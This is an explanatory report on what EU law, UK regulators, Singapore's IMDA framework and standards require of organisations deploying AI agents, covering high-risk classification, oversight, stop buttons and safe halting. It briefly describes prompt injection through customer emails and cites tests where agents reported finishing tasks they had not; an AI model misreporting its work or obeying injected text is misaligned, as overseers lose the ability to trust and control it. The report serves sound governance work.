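# What government and industry guidance on AI agents requires of deployers

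## AI agents, deployers and the kinds of rule that apply to them

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and uses tools to take several steps towards a goal. For example, an agent can look up an order, pay the refund and send the customer a letter about it, whereas a chatbot can only draft the letter for someone else to send. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers and process paperwork, and governments, regulators, standards bodies and software companies have all published rules or advice for organisations that use them. These texts differ greatly in how binding they are, so a company that wants to know whether it has to cap an agent's spending, or be able to switch the agent off, must first work out what kind of text it is reading.

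The word "agent" has no legal definition in the EU, as the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* acknowledges, and people use it for rather different things. The Commission still holds that the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers agents. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent will normally fit that definition, so the Act can apply to it without mentioning agents.

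### How an agent works

Most agents share the parts listed in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's media and communications regulator. The central part is a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Instructions in ordinary language set out its role and the rules it should follow. Memory holds information from earlier steps or sessions. Tools connect the model to other software, so the agent can read a file, change a database or make a payment. An agent usually also has controls, such as access permissions, and a log of what it did.

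Suppose an online shop runs an agent for refunds, and a customer writes that a €40 kettle arrived cracked. The software passes the message to the model with instructions that include the shop's refund policy. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The software runs the lookup and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then outputs a request to pay €40, and the software makes the payment and adds the confirmation to the text. In one more round, the agent emails the customer, and the run ends. Nobody wrote out this sequence beforehand. If the lookup had found no order, the model might have searched by name, asked for a receipt, or requested the payment anyway.

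The model produces a request, which ordinary software turns into a payment, so the model has no direct access to the shop's bank account. The shop can set the payment software to refuse any refund above €100, whatever the model outputs. The shop could instead write "never refund more than €100" into the model's instructions. The model will usually follow this rule, but it can misinterpret it, and a customer can include text in an email that leads the model to break it, an attack known as prompt injection.

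IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (the actions its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (how far it chooses its own steps). The two can vary independently. An agent that follows a fixed procedure may have permission to delete a database, and an agent that plans freely may have only read access to records. It is hard to list in advance the actions open to an agent that operates a whole computer or browser, because it can do whatever a person could do by clicking and typing.

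### Who supplies the agent and who deploys it

Several organisations may be involved in the shop's refund agent. A model developer trained the model. A platform provider runs the service on which others build and operate agents. A software company built the refund agent using the model and the platform, and now sells it. The shop is the deployer, because it uses the agent in its work under its own authority. Other firms may supply the tools, and customers or staff are the end users. One company can have several of these roles.

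The AI Act has a shorter list of roles. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, whether or not anyone pays. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Both definitions remain in the amended text of July 2026, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces. Article 3 does not define a platform, so a platform company's legal position depends on what it supplies.

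Under the EU AI Act, "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. A shop that builds its own refund agent on another company's model and runs it under the shop's name is therefore both a provider and a deployer. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the conditions under which organisations can also move from one role to another. The two roles carry different duties, and the main ones apply only to systems in certain high-risk categories.

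### Limits and approval points

A scope limit restricts which tools, data and systems an agent may use and which actions it may take. The shop might let its agent read orders but not change prices. A budget limit caps how much money, computing or time an agent may use, or how many actions it may take. An agent that may refund up to €100 at a time can still pay a thousand refunds of €99, so a shop that wants to limit its total losses needs a daily cap as well as a cap on each refund.

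A stopping rule is either a condition that requires the agent to halt or a way for a person to halt it. In practice, the same rule is often both a budget limit and a stopping rule. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires, and two automated tests check its answers. According to IMDA's case study, the system ends the run if the agent has not passed both tests within three attempts. The cap on attempts is a budget limit, and it is also a stopping rule because the system enforces it by ending the run. A logged warning alone would not be a stopping rule, because the agent could carry on. Stopping an agent does not reverse what it has already done, so halting the refund agent leaves yesterday's refunds in the customers' accounts.

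An approval point is a step that an agent may not take until a person approves it, such as a refund above €100. A shop can enforce this in its payment software, so that no large refund goes out without a manager's approval, or it can merely instruct the model to request approval.

### Five kinds of instrument

Whether a deployer must set any of these limits depends partly on the kind of text that mentions them. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a regulation, such as the AI Act, is binding in its entirety and directly applicable in every member state. A directive binds member states to a result but lets them choose the means, so a deployer usually has to look for its duties in the national law that implements the directive. EU recommendations and opinions are not binding.

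Regulators also issue statements about how they read the law. On 30 October 2026, four UK regulators, responsible for competition, financial services, data protection and communications, published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* through their joint forum, the DRCF. It covers how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents. Such a statement creates no new offence, but it shows deployers how the body that enforces a duty is likely to interpret it. The same is true of the European Commission's guidelines on what counts as an AI system, which Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, describes as not legally binding. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

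A voluntary framework, such as IMDA's, sets out good practice for organisations that choose to follow it. A technical standard does something similar in a form that an auditor can test. ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that publish many of these standards, state in their drafting rules (ISO/IEC, 2021) that a standard does not in itself oblige anyone to follow it, but that legislation or a contract can create the obligation by referring to the standard.

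A contract binds the parties to it. The shop accepts the platform's terms when it signs up, and may make promises to its own business customers about security or data. Contracts are also the usual way for voluntary guidance to become binding. If the shop promises a customer that it will follow a voluntary framework, it must do what it promised that customer, although the framework remains voluntary for everyone else.

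### What "shall", "should" and "consider" do

In the articles of an EU law, "shall" marks a duty. In an ISO or IEC standard, it marks a requirement that an organisation has to meet only if it wants to claim conformance. The drafting rules for these standards reserve "must" for constraints from outside the standard, such as a country's laws, so writers cannot use it in place of "shall".

The meaning of "should" varies more. In a standard it marks a recommendation, but it carries more weight in guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO's *Must, should, could* explains that "must" refers to legislation or binding case law, "should" to what the regulator expects unless there is a good reason to do otherwise, and "could" to an option. An organisation that departs from a "should" has to be able to show that its own approach also complies with the law. These definitions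 apply only to ICO guidance that says it uses them.

"Should consider" is common in guidance on agents, and it is weaker than "should". For example, if a law provides that deployers shall set a spending ceiling, a deployer without one is in breach. If a framework recommends that deployers should set one, the same deployer has departed from the advice. If the framework recommends only that deployers should consider setting one, a deployer that briefly discussed the idea and rejected it has followed the recommendation.

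Advice can still matter in a dispute. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing about standards in the newsletter of a German workplace-safety body, warn that judges and contract partners may expect a company to have known and followed relevant content even where the standard did not make it mandatory. Deployers therefore have a reason to record why they ignored a recommendation, even though it is still not a legal duty.

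### Legally binding and technically enforced

A limit described as "binding" on an agent may be legally binding, technically enforced, or both. It is legally binding if a law or contract requires someone to comply with it and a breach has consequences. It is technically enforced if software outside the model stops the agent from exceeding it, whatever the model outputs.

Rules on algorithmic trading, which predate today's AI agents, combine a legal requirement with a technical control. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), in its chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to run certain controls before orders reach the market. These include price collars, which automatically block or cancel orders outside set prices, and maximum values and volumes for an order. A firm without these controls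 breaks the law, and the controls themselves would stop an oversized order from an AI agent as they would from any other program.

The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation is legally binding, but it does not itself block manipulative messages. If a company's sales agent repeatedly pressures a vulnerable customer, the legal consequences come after the messages have been sent. The Commission notes that compliance may require building safeguards into the agent's design.

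The payroll agent run by Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, has a transfer limit that is enforced technically but not set by any legal rule. According to IMDA's case study, the human resources director issues a digital credential before each monthly run. The credential names the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer at the base salary plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any action it does not allow. The company chose the cap and can raise it for the next run.

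If the shop adopted it voluntarily and no software checks the amount, the refund agent's written instruction never to pay more than €100 is neither an outside requirement nor a technical control. IMDA advises against relying on such instructions for higher-risk actions and prefers controls that prevent the tool call.

The law may require a firm to have the means to stop a system but leave the use of those means to a person. Article 12 of the European Commission's trading regulation requires a firm to have a "kill functionality" with which it can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders in an emergency. *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from ESMA, the EU's financial markets authority, likewise describes an ability that the firm must have. Software cancels the orders once the firm calls for it. Trades that have already gone through stay in place.

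### Four questions for each rule

A deployer can learn a lot about a rule from its wording and the kind of document it appears in, but needs a more specific test before acting on it. The rest of this report applies the same four questions to each rule.

1. Who owes the duty?
2. What exactly does the rule limit?
3. How can someone check compliance?
4. What follows from a breach?

The investment firm is responsible for the trading controls, even if it bought the software from someone else. The rule limits the price, value and volume of orders, among other things, but gives no figure in euros. The firm must set its own maximum order value to keep out orders of "uncommonly large" value. A supervisor can check whether the control exists and whether it blocks an oversized test order. The firm must also test its business continuity arrangements every year, and these must allow it to shut down its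 trading algorithm. A firm that fails to meet any of these requirements answers to its financial supervisor.

IMDA advises that organisations deploying agents "should consider defining limits" on an agent's access to tools and data, but leaves the choice of limit to them. An outsider could perhaps check the minutes of a meeting or the agent's permissions, but the advice sets no figure to compare them with. ISO and IEC would not accept a requirement in that form, because their drafting rules allow only requirements that someone can verify objectively and rule out phrases such as "sufficiently strong". The framework itself sets no consequence for ignoring the advice. A customer whose contract promises compliance with the framework may have a claim, but would have to show what the promise to "consider" a limit was worth.

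## Deciding whether the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply to an agent

The AI Act's main duties for deployers, including those on human oversight and suspending a system, apply only to high-risk AI systems. A deployer therefore has to classify its agent to know whether it has these duties. The classification depends mostly on what the agent is for, and hardly at all on how freely it plans.

The Act has no separate category for agents. They normally count as AI systems, and the European Commission notes that they typically also contain a general-purpose AI model, one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act has rules for both, but the duties attached to the model fall on the company that supplies it, so a deployer mainly needs the rules on AI systems.

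Under other provisions of the Act, the Commission can consider a model's autonomy and tool use when deciding whether the model poses a "systemic risk", and it must consider how autonomously a type of system acts before adding a new use to the high-risk list (Article 7). Deployers classify their agents using the current list.

### The two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and if that product must pass a conformity assessment by an outside body. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives robot-assisted surgery as an example.

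In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified what counts as a safety component under Article 6(1). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act. A system used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as user assistance, convenience or service efficiency, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that compiles usage statistics for a surgical robot would normally fall outside Article 6(1), while an agent that steers the robot's arm would probably fall within it.

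Most office agents are unrelated to regulated products, so their deployers can go straight to Article 6(2) and Annex III. The annex lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), so an agent that works in one of these areas is covered only if its specific use is listed. For example, a bank's use of an agent to evaluate whether a person is creditworthy is listed, but its use of one to write marketing emails is not.

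A company cannot take its agent off the high-risk list by having an employee approve each decision. The Commission reasons that human involvement does not change what a system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight cannot also exempt a system from being classed as high-risk.

### Exemptions for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to show that it meant the system for at least one of four kinds of task:

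- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed, such as flagging contradictions in a finished report
- detecting patterns in past decisions or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions that apply to a benefits claim

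The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. An agent that files visa documents into fixed folders could be exempt, but not if it also labels some of them "less useful", because the label is a judgement about the evidence. An agent that gives a benefits officer the relevant rules is doing preparatory work, but one that recommends a decision on the claim is not.

No exemption is available if the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, behaviour or economic situation. Predicting from people's records who will repay a loan is profiling, but sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

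The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasons before the system goes on the market or into service, and it must register the system in an EU database. The Commission encourages deployers to check the entry. If the exemption applies, neither the provider nor the deployer has high-risk duties for the system. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, can reassess the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

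Agents often consist of several parts, and the Commission would classify parts that jointly influence a decision as one system. Suppose a welfare office links three agents. One copies data from applications, a second recommends who qualifies for a benefit, and a third drafts the letters. The copying agent might be exempt on its own, but the office could not claim that exemption here because the copied data feeds an assessment of eligibility, which the Act lists as a high-risk use.

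The draft is not quite consistent on this point. One paragraph covers agentic systems only if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Another, read literally, denies the exemption to any component of a complex interconnected system "such as agentic AI systems". The narrower reading fits Article 6(3) better, because the exemption depends on whether a system materially influences a decision.

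### The intended purpose of an all-purpose agent

Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions for use, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. This definition works well for a credit-scoring program, but less well for an agent that can operate any program on an employee's computer, because the same agent might tidy a spreadsheet and later rank loan applicants.

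The European Commission proposes to decide whether an agent is high-risk by looking at how its provider presents it. If the provider describes the agent as suitable for almost any use and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent's intended purpose includes those uses and it is high-risk. This applies especially where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertisements show the agent being used for one, such as screening borrowers.

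The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion of the high-risk rules, which could bring in providers and deployers of ordinary chatbots and agentic systems. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, instead argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose by determining the specific use, and so may take on the provider's obligations. That is hard to reconcile with Article 3, which refers to the use intended "by the provider". Article 25 separately covers users who choose a new purpose.

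On the Commission's reading, the uses a supplier markets or excludes determine which company has the provider's duties. A supplier that markets its agent for every business task is already the provider of a high-risk system. If the supplier clearly and consistently excludes credit decisions but a bank uses the agent for them anyway, the bank becomes the provider. Deployers should therefore read a supplier's exclusions before choosing an agent, and keep a copy.

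The European Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline in Article 6(5), and took comments until 23 July. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reported that adoption was planned for the end of 2026. A deployer should check for a final version before relying on the passages about agents. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

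### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's obligations for a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service, although a contract can allocate the obligations differently
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

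Suppose a bank licenses an office agent whose supplier has ruled out its use for credit decisions. If the bank then connects the agent to its loan applications and instructs it to score each applicant, it changes the agent's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has written no software. Once the high-risk rules apply, the bank will need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, among other things.

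The original provider must normally give the bank, as the new provider, technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. Article 25 lifts that obligation if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The bank would then have to document a system that it did not build and may not be able to inspect.

A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its purpose. Deployers can easily make such changes to an agent, since they may only need to connect a new tool or select a different model. For example, a bank that lets an agent pay out loans may well have substantially modified it if the provider assessed it only for reading credit files, but not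 if the assessment already covered payments.

The Act is less clear about a single employee who pastes a loan application into an office agent against company policy. Article 25 sets no threshold for how often or how formally someone must use a system for a new purpose before the system's purpose counts as changed. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until it publishes them, a deployer can reduce the risk by blocking the agent's access to systems that hold loan files, which also leaves evidence of what the company meant the agent to do.

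### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The amendment postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems by sixteen months and those for regulated products by a year. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. These are the dates that matter most to deployers of agents:

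| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Article 4 on AI literacy and the original prohibitions in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 on transparency, and most other rules outside the high-risk category |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions in Article 5 on sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for certain systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
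| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products covered by Annex I |

Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market or in service before a cut-off date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. The Commission's draft still gives the pre-amendment cut-off of 2 August 2026, so a deployer hoping to use this exemption will need to check the amended Act for the current date. An agent may soon lose the exemption if its supplier keeps replacing the model and adding tools.

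### Duties that already apply

In December 2026, a company that deploys an agent can have duties under Articles 4, 5 and 50, whether or not the agent is high-risk.

Article 4 applies to both providers and deployers. It originally required them to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff who work with AI. Since the amendment, they must take measures to support the development of that literacy, but are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level for any individual. An inspector could ask for training materials and attendance records, but would have no required level of literacy to check them against.

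Article 5 bans certain practices outright, for deployers as well as providers. One ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, where this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect, so a debt-collection agent that pressured people in financial distress into harmful loans could break the law even if nobody had designed it to do so. To check for this, a deployer has to read the agent's messages to people, because its settings may look harmless.

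Another ban, which affects call centres, prohibits employers from using AI to infer their employees' emotions at work, for instance from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The newest prohibitions, on sexual images, apply to a deployer only if it uses the system for the purpose of making such material.

Article 50 sets separate duties for providers and deployers. The provider of an agent that interacts directly with people must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Providers must also mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect, with some exceptions. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for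 it. Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission issued guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026.

None of the three articles limits an agent's spending, running time or number of actions, so a deployer can comply with all of them without setting any such limits. Article 5 comes closest to limiting an agent's scope, since it forbids certain uses, but it does not specify which tools or permissions an agent may have.

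### Fines

The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act's general rules on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported. Article 99 sets the maximum fines:

- for a prohibited practice under Article 5, €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover
- for breaching the main duties of providers or deployers of high-risk systems, or Article 50, €15 million or 3%
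- for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, €7.5 million or 1%

The limit is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower one for a small or medium-sized enterprise. For a prohibited practice, a bank with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €140 million, and a small firm with a turnover of €10 million could face up to €700,000. Article 99 sets no maximum for breaches of Article 4, so any penalty depends on national law. Authorities cannot fine a deployer for breaching a high-risk duty before that duty applies.

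### Classifying three agents

An agent that writes and tests code for a software company's online shop is not high-risk, provided that its supplier has not also offered it for a use listed in Annex III, because writing code is not a listed use. If the company used the agent's records to evaluate its programmers' performance, it would be moving into the employment uses in Annex III. If an electricity supplier put a similar agent in charge of a safety function on its network, the agent could fall under critical infrastructure. A coding agent can write a credit-scoring program without being high-risk itself, but if that program is an AI system, it needs its own classification.

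The refund agent that answers a shop's customers is not high-risk either. Even in lending, the European Commission places customer support outside the high-risk category if the agent only explains an application form or handles complaints. The agent may also comment on how particular answers could affect the chance of approval, as long as it plays no part in the assessment. A telephone company's agent would be high-risk if it scored customers' payment histories to decide who may have a contract, because telecommunications count as an essential service. The shop still has to comply with Article 50. If it built the agent itself, it is the provider and is responsible for telling customers that they are dealing with AI.

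An agent that decides on loans to individuals is high-risk under point 5(b) of Annex III, which covers evaluating people's creditworthiness and establishing their credit scores. The agent is still high-risk if it only recommends a decision and a bank employee makes it. The exemptions do not apply because the agent evaluates people's economic situation from their personal data, which is profiling.

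The Commission's draft excludes from this use agents that assess only companies, agents whose main purpose is to detect fraud, and agents that only set the interest rate. An agent that assesses the borrower and sets the rate in a single process is high-risk. The draft also excludes special loans, such as those for leisure or travel, on the ground that they are not essential services. If a bank uses one agent for both mortgages and holiday loans, that agent is high-risk.

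From 2 December 2027, the bank will have to follow the oversight and suspension rules in Articles 14 and 26. Article 27 also requires it to assess the agent's impact on fundamental rights before first using it, and to send the results to the market surveillance authority. The assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, how they might be harmed and what the bank will do if they are. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that the Commission had published a draft template for these assessments and was taking comments until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it.

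## Assigning oversight and stopping an agent under the EU AI Act

An agent's freedom to plan its own steps has little effect on whether it is high-risk, but it affects how closely people must supervise a high-risk agent. Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the provider must design the agent so that people can oversee it. The deployer must supply those people and suspend the agent if it puts others at risk.

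Suppose a bank buys an agent that assesses applicants for personal loans, pays out the loans it approves and sets up the repayments. By December 2027, when these duties start, the bank will need to know which oversight measures come with the agent and which it must arrange itself. It will also need to know what happens if someone stops the agent after it has paid out a loan but before it has set up the repayments.

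### Oversight measures that the provider builds in or specifies

Article 14(3) gives the provider two ways to arrange oversight, which it may combine. The provider can build a measure into the agent before sale, where technically feasible, such as a screen on which bank staff can cancel a pending payment. It can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a credit officer read each refusal before the applicant hears of it, which only the bank can arrange.

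Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the agent in a form that enables the overseers to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
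- (e) intervene, or interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A bank that builds its own lending agent is also the provider, so it has to build the stop button itself. The Act's words "as appropriate and proportionate" leave some room for argument. The provider of a program that only scores applicants overnight might argue that it needs no stop button because staff can ignore the scores, but that would be hard to argue for an agent that pays out money.

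The Act does not specify how the stop button should work. A button that only adds a stop request to the model's input would be a poor way to comply with point (e), because the model might carry on. Cutting off the agent's access to its tools would technically enforce the halt.

The oversight required by Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. This covers an agent that refuses loan applicants because of their ethnic origin, but not one that harms only the bank by lending at unprofitably low rates.

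Article 14 requires human approval only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. *Recital 73*, in the Act's preamble, gives the serious consequences of a wrong match as the reason. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Article 14 does not itself require anyone to approve a loan before the agent pays it out.

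A provider that builds on another company's model may not know enough about that model to explain the agent's behaviour to overseers. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's disclosure rules for model developers are not detailed enough to solve this problem. Article 25(4) partly addresses it by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider still has to negotiate that agreement, possibly with a much larger company.

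### The deployer's duties in Article 26

Article 26(1) requires the bank to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure it uses the agent according to the instructions for use. If the instructions cover only personal loans, the bank may not use the agent for mortgages. It could enforce this by denying the agent access to the mortgage system.

The bank must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The Act sets no minimum qualification and no maximum number of agents or decisions per overseer. Authority is probably the easiest of these requirements to test. An analyst who has to find a manager before stopping the agent does not have the authority to stop it, even if the job description grants it.

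Under Article 26(4), the bank must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the agent's purpose. It must also monitor the agent according to the instructions for use.

Article 26(5) contains the main stopping rule for deployers. If the bank has reason to consider that using the agent as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend its use of the system. Suppose a credit officer notices that the agent refuses almost everyone with a foreign-sounding name. The bank cannot wait for proof of discrimination, and it cannot keep the agent running while staff correct individual refusals. However, the Act sets no deadline in hours for suspending the agent and no conditions for restarting it.

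Read literally, this duty covers only risks that arise when the deployer follows the instructions. A bank that ignored the instructions would already be breaching Article 26(1) and would have to end that use anyway.

The Act treats a financial institution as having met its monitoring obligation if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. The text mentions only monitoring, so the institution should assume that it still has to suspend a dangerous agent.

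A "serious incident" triggers a faster report. The term covers:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A run of discriminatory refusals could qualify as a serious incident even if no applicant had complained.

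The agent's logs should help the bank find such patterns. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, including those relevant to the deployer's monitoring. The bank must keep any logs it controls for a period appropriate to the agent's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If the provider hosts the agent and holds the logs, the bank should secure access to them in the contract, because Article 26(6) gives it no right to obtain them.

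The bank must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is used to make, or help make, decisions about them. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk agent in the workplace.

### The impact assessment under Article 27

Article 27 requires only some deployers to assess an agent's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. These are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use agents to assess creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. A private employer whose agent ranks job applicants usually has no such duty, even though the agent is high-risk.

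The lending bank must describe how long and how often it intends to use the agent, and how it implements human oversight according to the instructions for use. The July 2026 amendment allows it to copy or refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, a similar exercise that EU data protection law already requires in some cases.

Gardhouse and colleagues object that an occasional assessment is a poor fit for agents, whose behaviour may change regularly. Article 27(2) partly addresses this by requiring the deployer to update the assessment when its information is out of date. But the duty arises only if the deployer "considers" that something has changed, so a bank that never checks might never have to update it.

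### Whether deployers must carry out the provider's measures

A provider may specify that a credit officer should read every refusal, but it is not entirely clear that the bank must arrange this. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it need not. In their view, the general duty to follow the instructions for use does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms, and Article 26(5) requires only passive observation and, when risks arise, suspension. On this reading, the provider would have to design oversight measures that the deployer, the company closest to the agent's work, could leave unused.

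The text of the Act supports the opposite reading. Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions for use to include the human oversight measures referred to in Article 14, including those the provider leaves to the deployer. Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take measures to ensure that it uses the system in accordance with those instructions. A bank that skips the credit officer's review is therefore not following the instructions.

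Article 26(3) supports this reading because it preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording would make little sense if the deployer were free not to implement them. The bank can choose which credit officer reads the refusals, but someone must read them. Article 27(1)(e) also implies that deployers implement oversight according to the instructions.

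VDE, a German technology association, lists implementing oversight measures among the deployer's tasks and cites Article 26(3). In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues write more cautiously that setting an agent's rules before it runs "could" be a deployer's obligation under Article 26.

The case for a duty still has two weaknesses. First, Article 26(3) does not itself order deployers to do anything, so the duty has to come from Article 26(1). That provision requires only "appropriate" measures, and a bank might argue that reading every refusal was out of proportion to the risk. Second, the instructions may be vague. If they recommend only "adequate human supervision", the bank has almost nothing specific to implement and an inspector has almost nothing to check. The criticism by Gardhouse and colleagues is most persuasive on this point, because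 a deployer's duties can be only as precise as the instructions it receives.

The duties do not apply yet, so no court has had to decide the question. The Commission planned to issue guidelines in 2026 on the obligations of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, according to the European Office of Cyprus's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Until the answer is clear, a bank would be unwise to treat the provider's measures as optional. It should read them before buying the agent, since they may require staff it does not have.

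### Halting safely in the middle of a transaction

The Act does not define a "safe state". For a program that only produces scores, almost any halt is safe. An agent that acts through several other systems can leave them inconsistent, and what a safe halt requires then depends on how far it has got. For the lending agent, the possibilities include these:

| When someone stops the agent | What is left unfinished | A safe way to halt |
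|---|---|---|
| After it has scored the applicant | No decision exists yet | Stop at once and pass the application to an employee |
| After it has sent a loan offer | The customer may accept at any moment | Block the payment and have an employee take over the offer |
| While a payment is on its way to another bank | Nobody can yet tell whether the payment will succeed | Wait for confirmation and do not send the payment again |
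| After the payment, before it has set up the repayments | The customer has the money but no repayment plan | Complete the repayment plan, or alert an employee who can |

Stopping an agent immediately is not always the safest option. If the agent has already paid out the loan, letting it set up the repayment plan before it stops may protect the customer better, since a missing plan could later look like a missed payment. Similarly, an agent that controls a water supply should not halt with a valve in a dangerous position.

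Software can often undo a half-finished set of changes within one database (a rollback), but it cannot recall an email or take back money that has reached another bank. The lender would have to ask for the money back, and the customer might already have spent it.

The provider therefore has to decide in advance, for each step, whether a halt should complete the step, undo it or leave it for a person. It also has to make sure the stop reaches any scheduled payments and other agents the lending agent has started. Otherwise the screen might show that the agent has stopped while money continues to leave the bank.

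Overseers should not rely on the agent's account of what it has finished. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported completing a task when the system's state showed they had not. To find out whether a payment went through, an employee should check the payment system's records.

### Agents that act too fast or cannot undo their actions

A stop button helps only if someone presses it in time. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that people can oversee agents that act at superhuman speed and interact with other agents. They describe a kill switch as a mechanism that shuts a system down when certain events occur, and point out that someone has to specify those events in advance. This will often be impossible for an agent that works in novel situations. Rollbacks need a safe state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that oversight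 can be expensive enough to remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

The point about specifying events applies to automatic shutdowns, whereas a person can press the stop button in Article 14(4)(e) for a reason nobody foresaw. But that person first has to notice the problem. If the lending agent completes a loan in twenty seconds, an employee has little chance of stopping a particular bad loan but can still prevent later ones.

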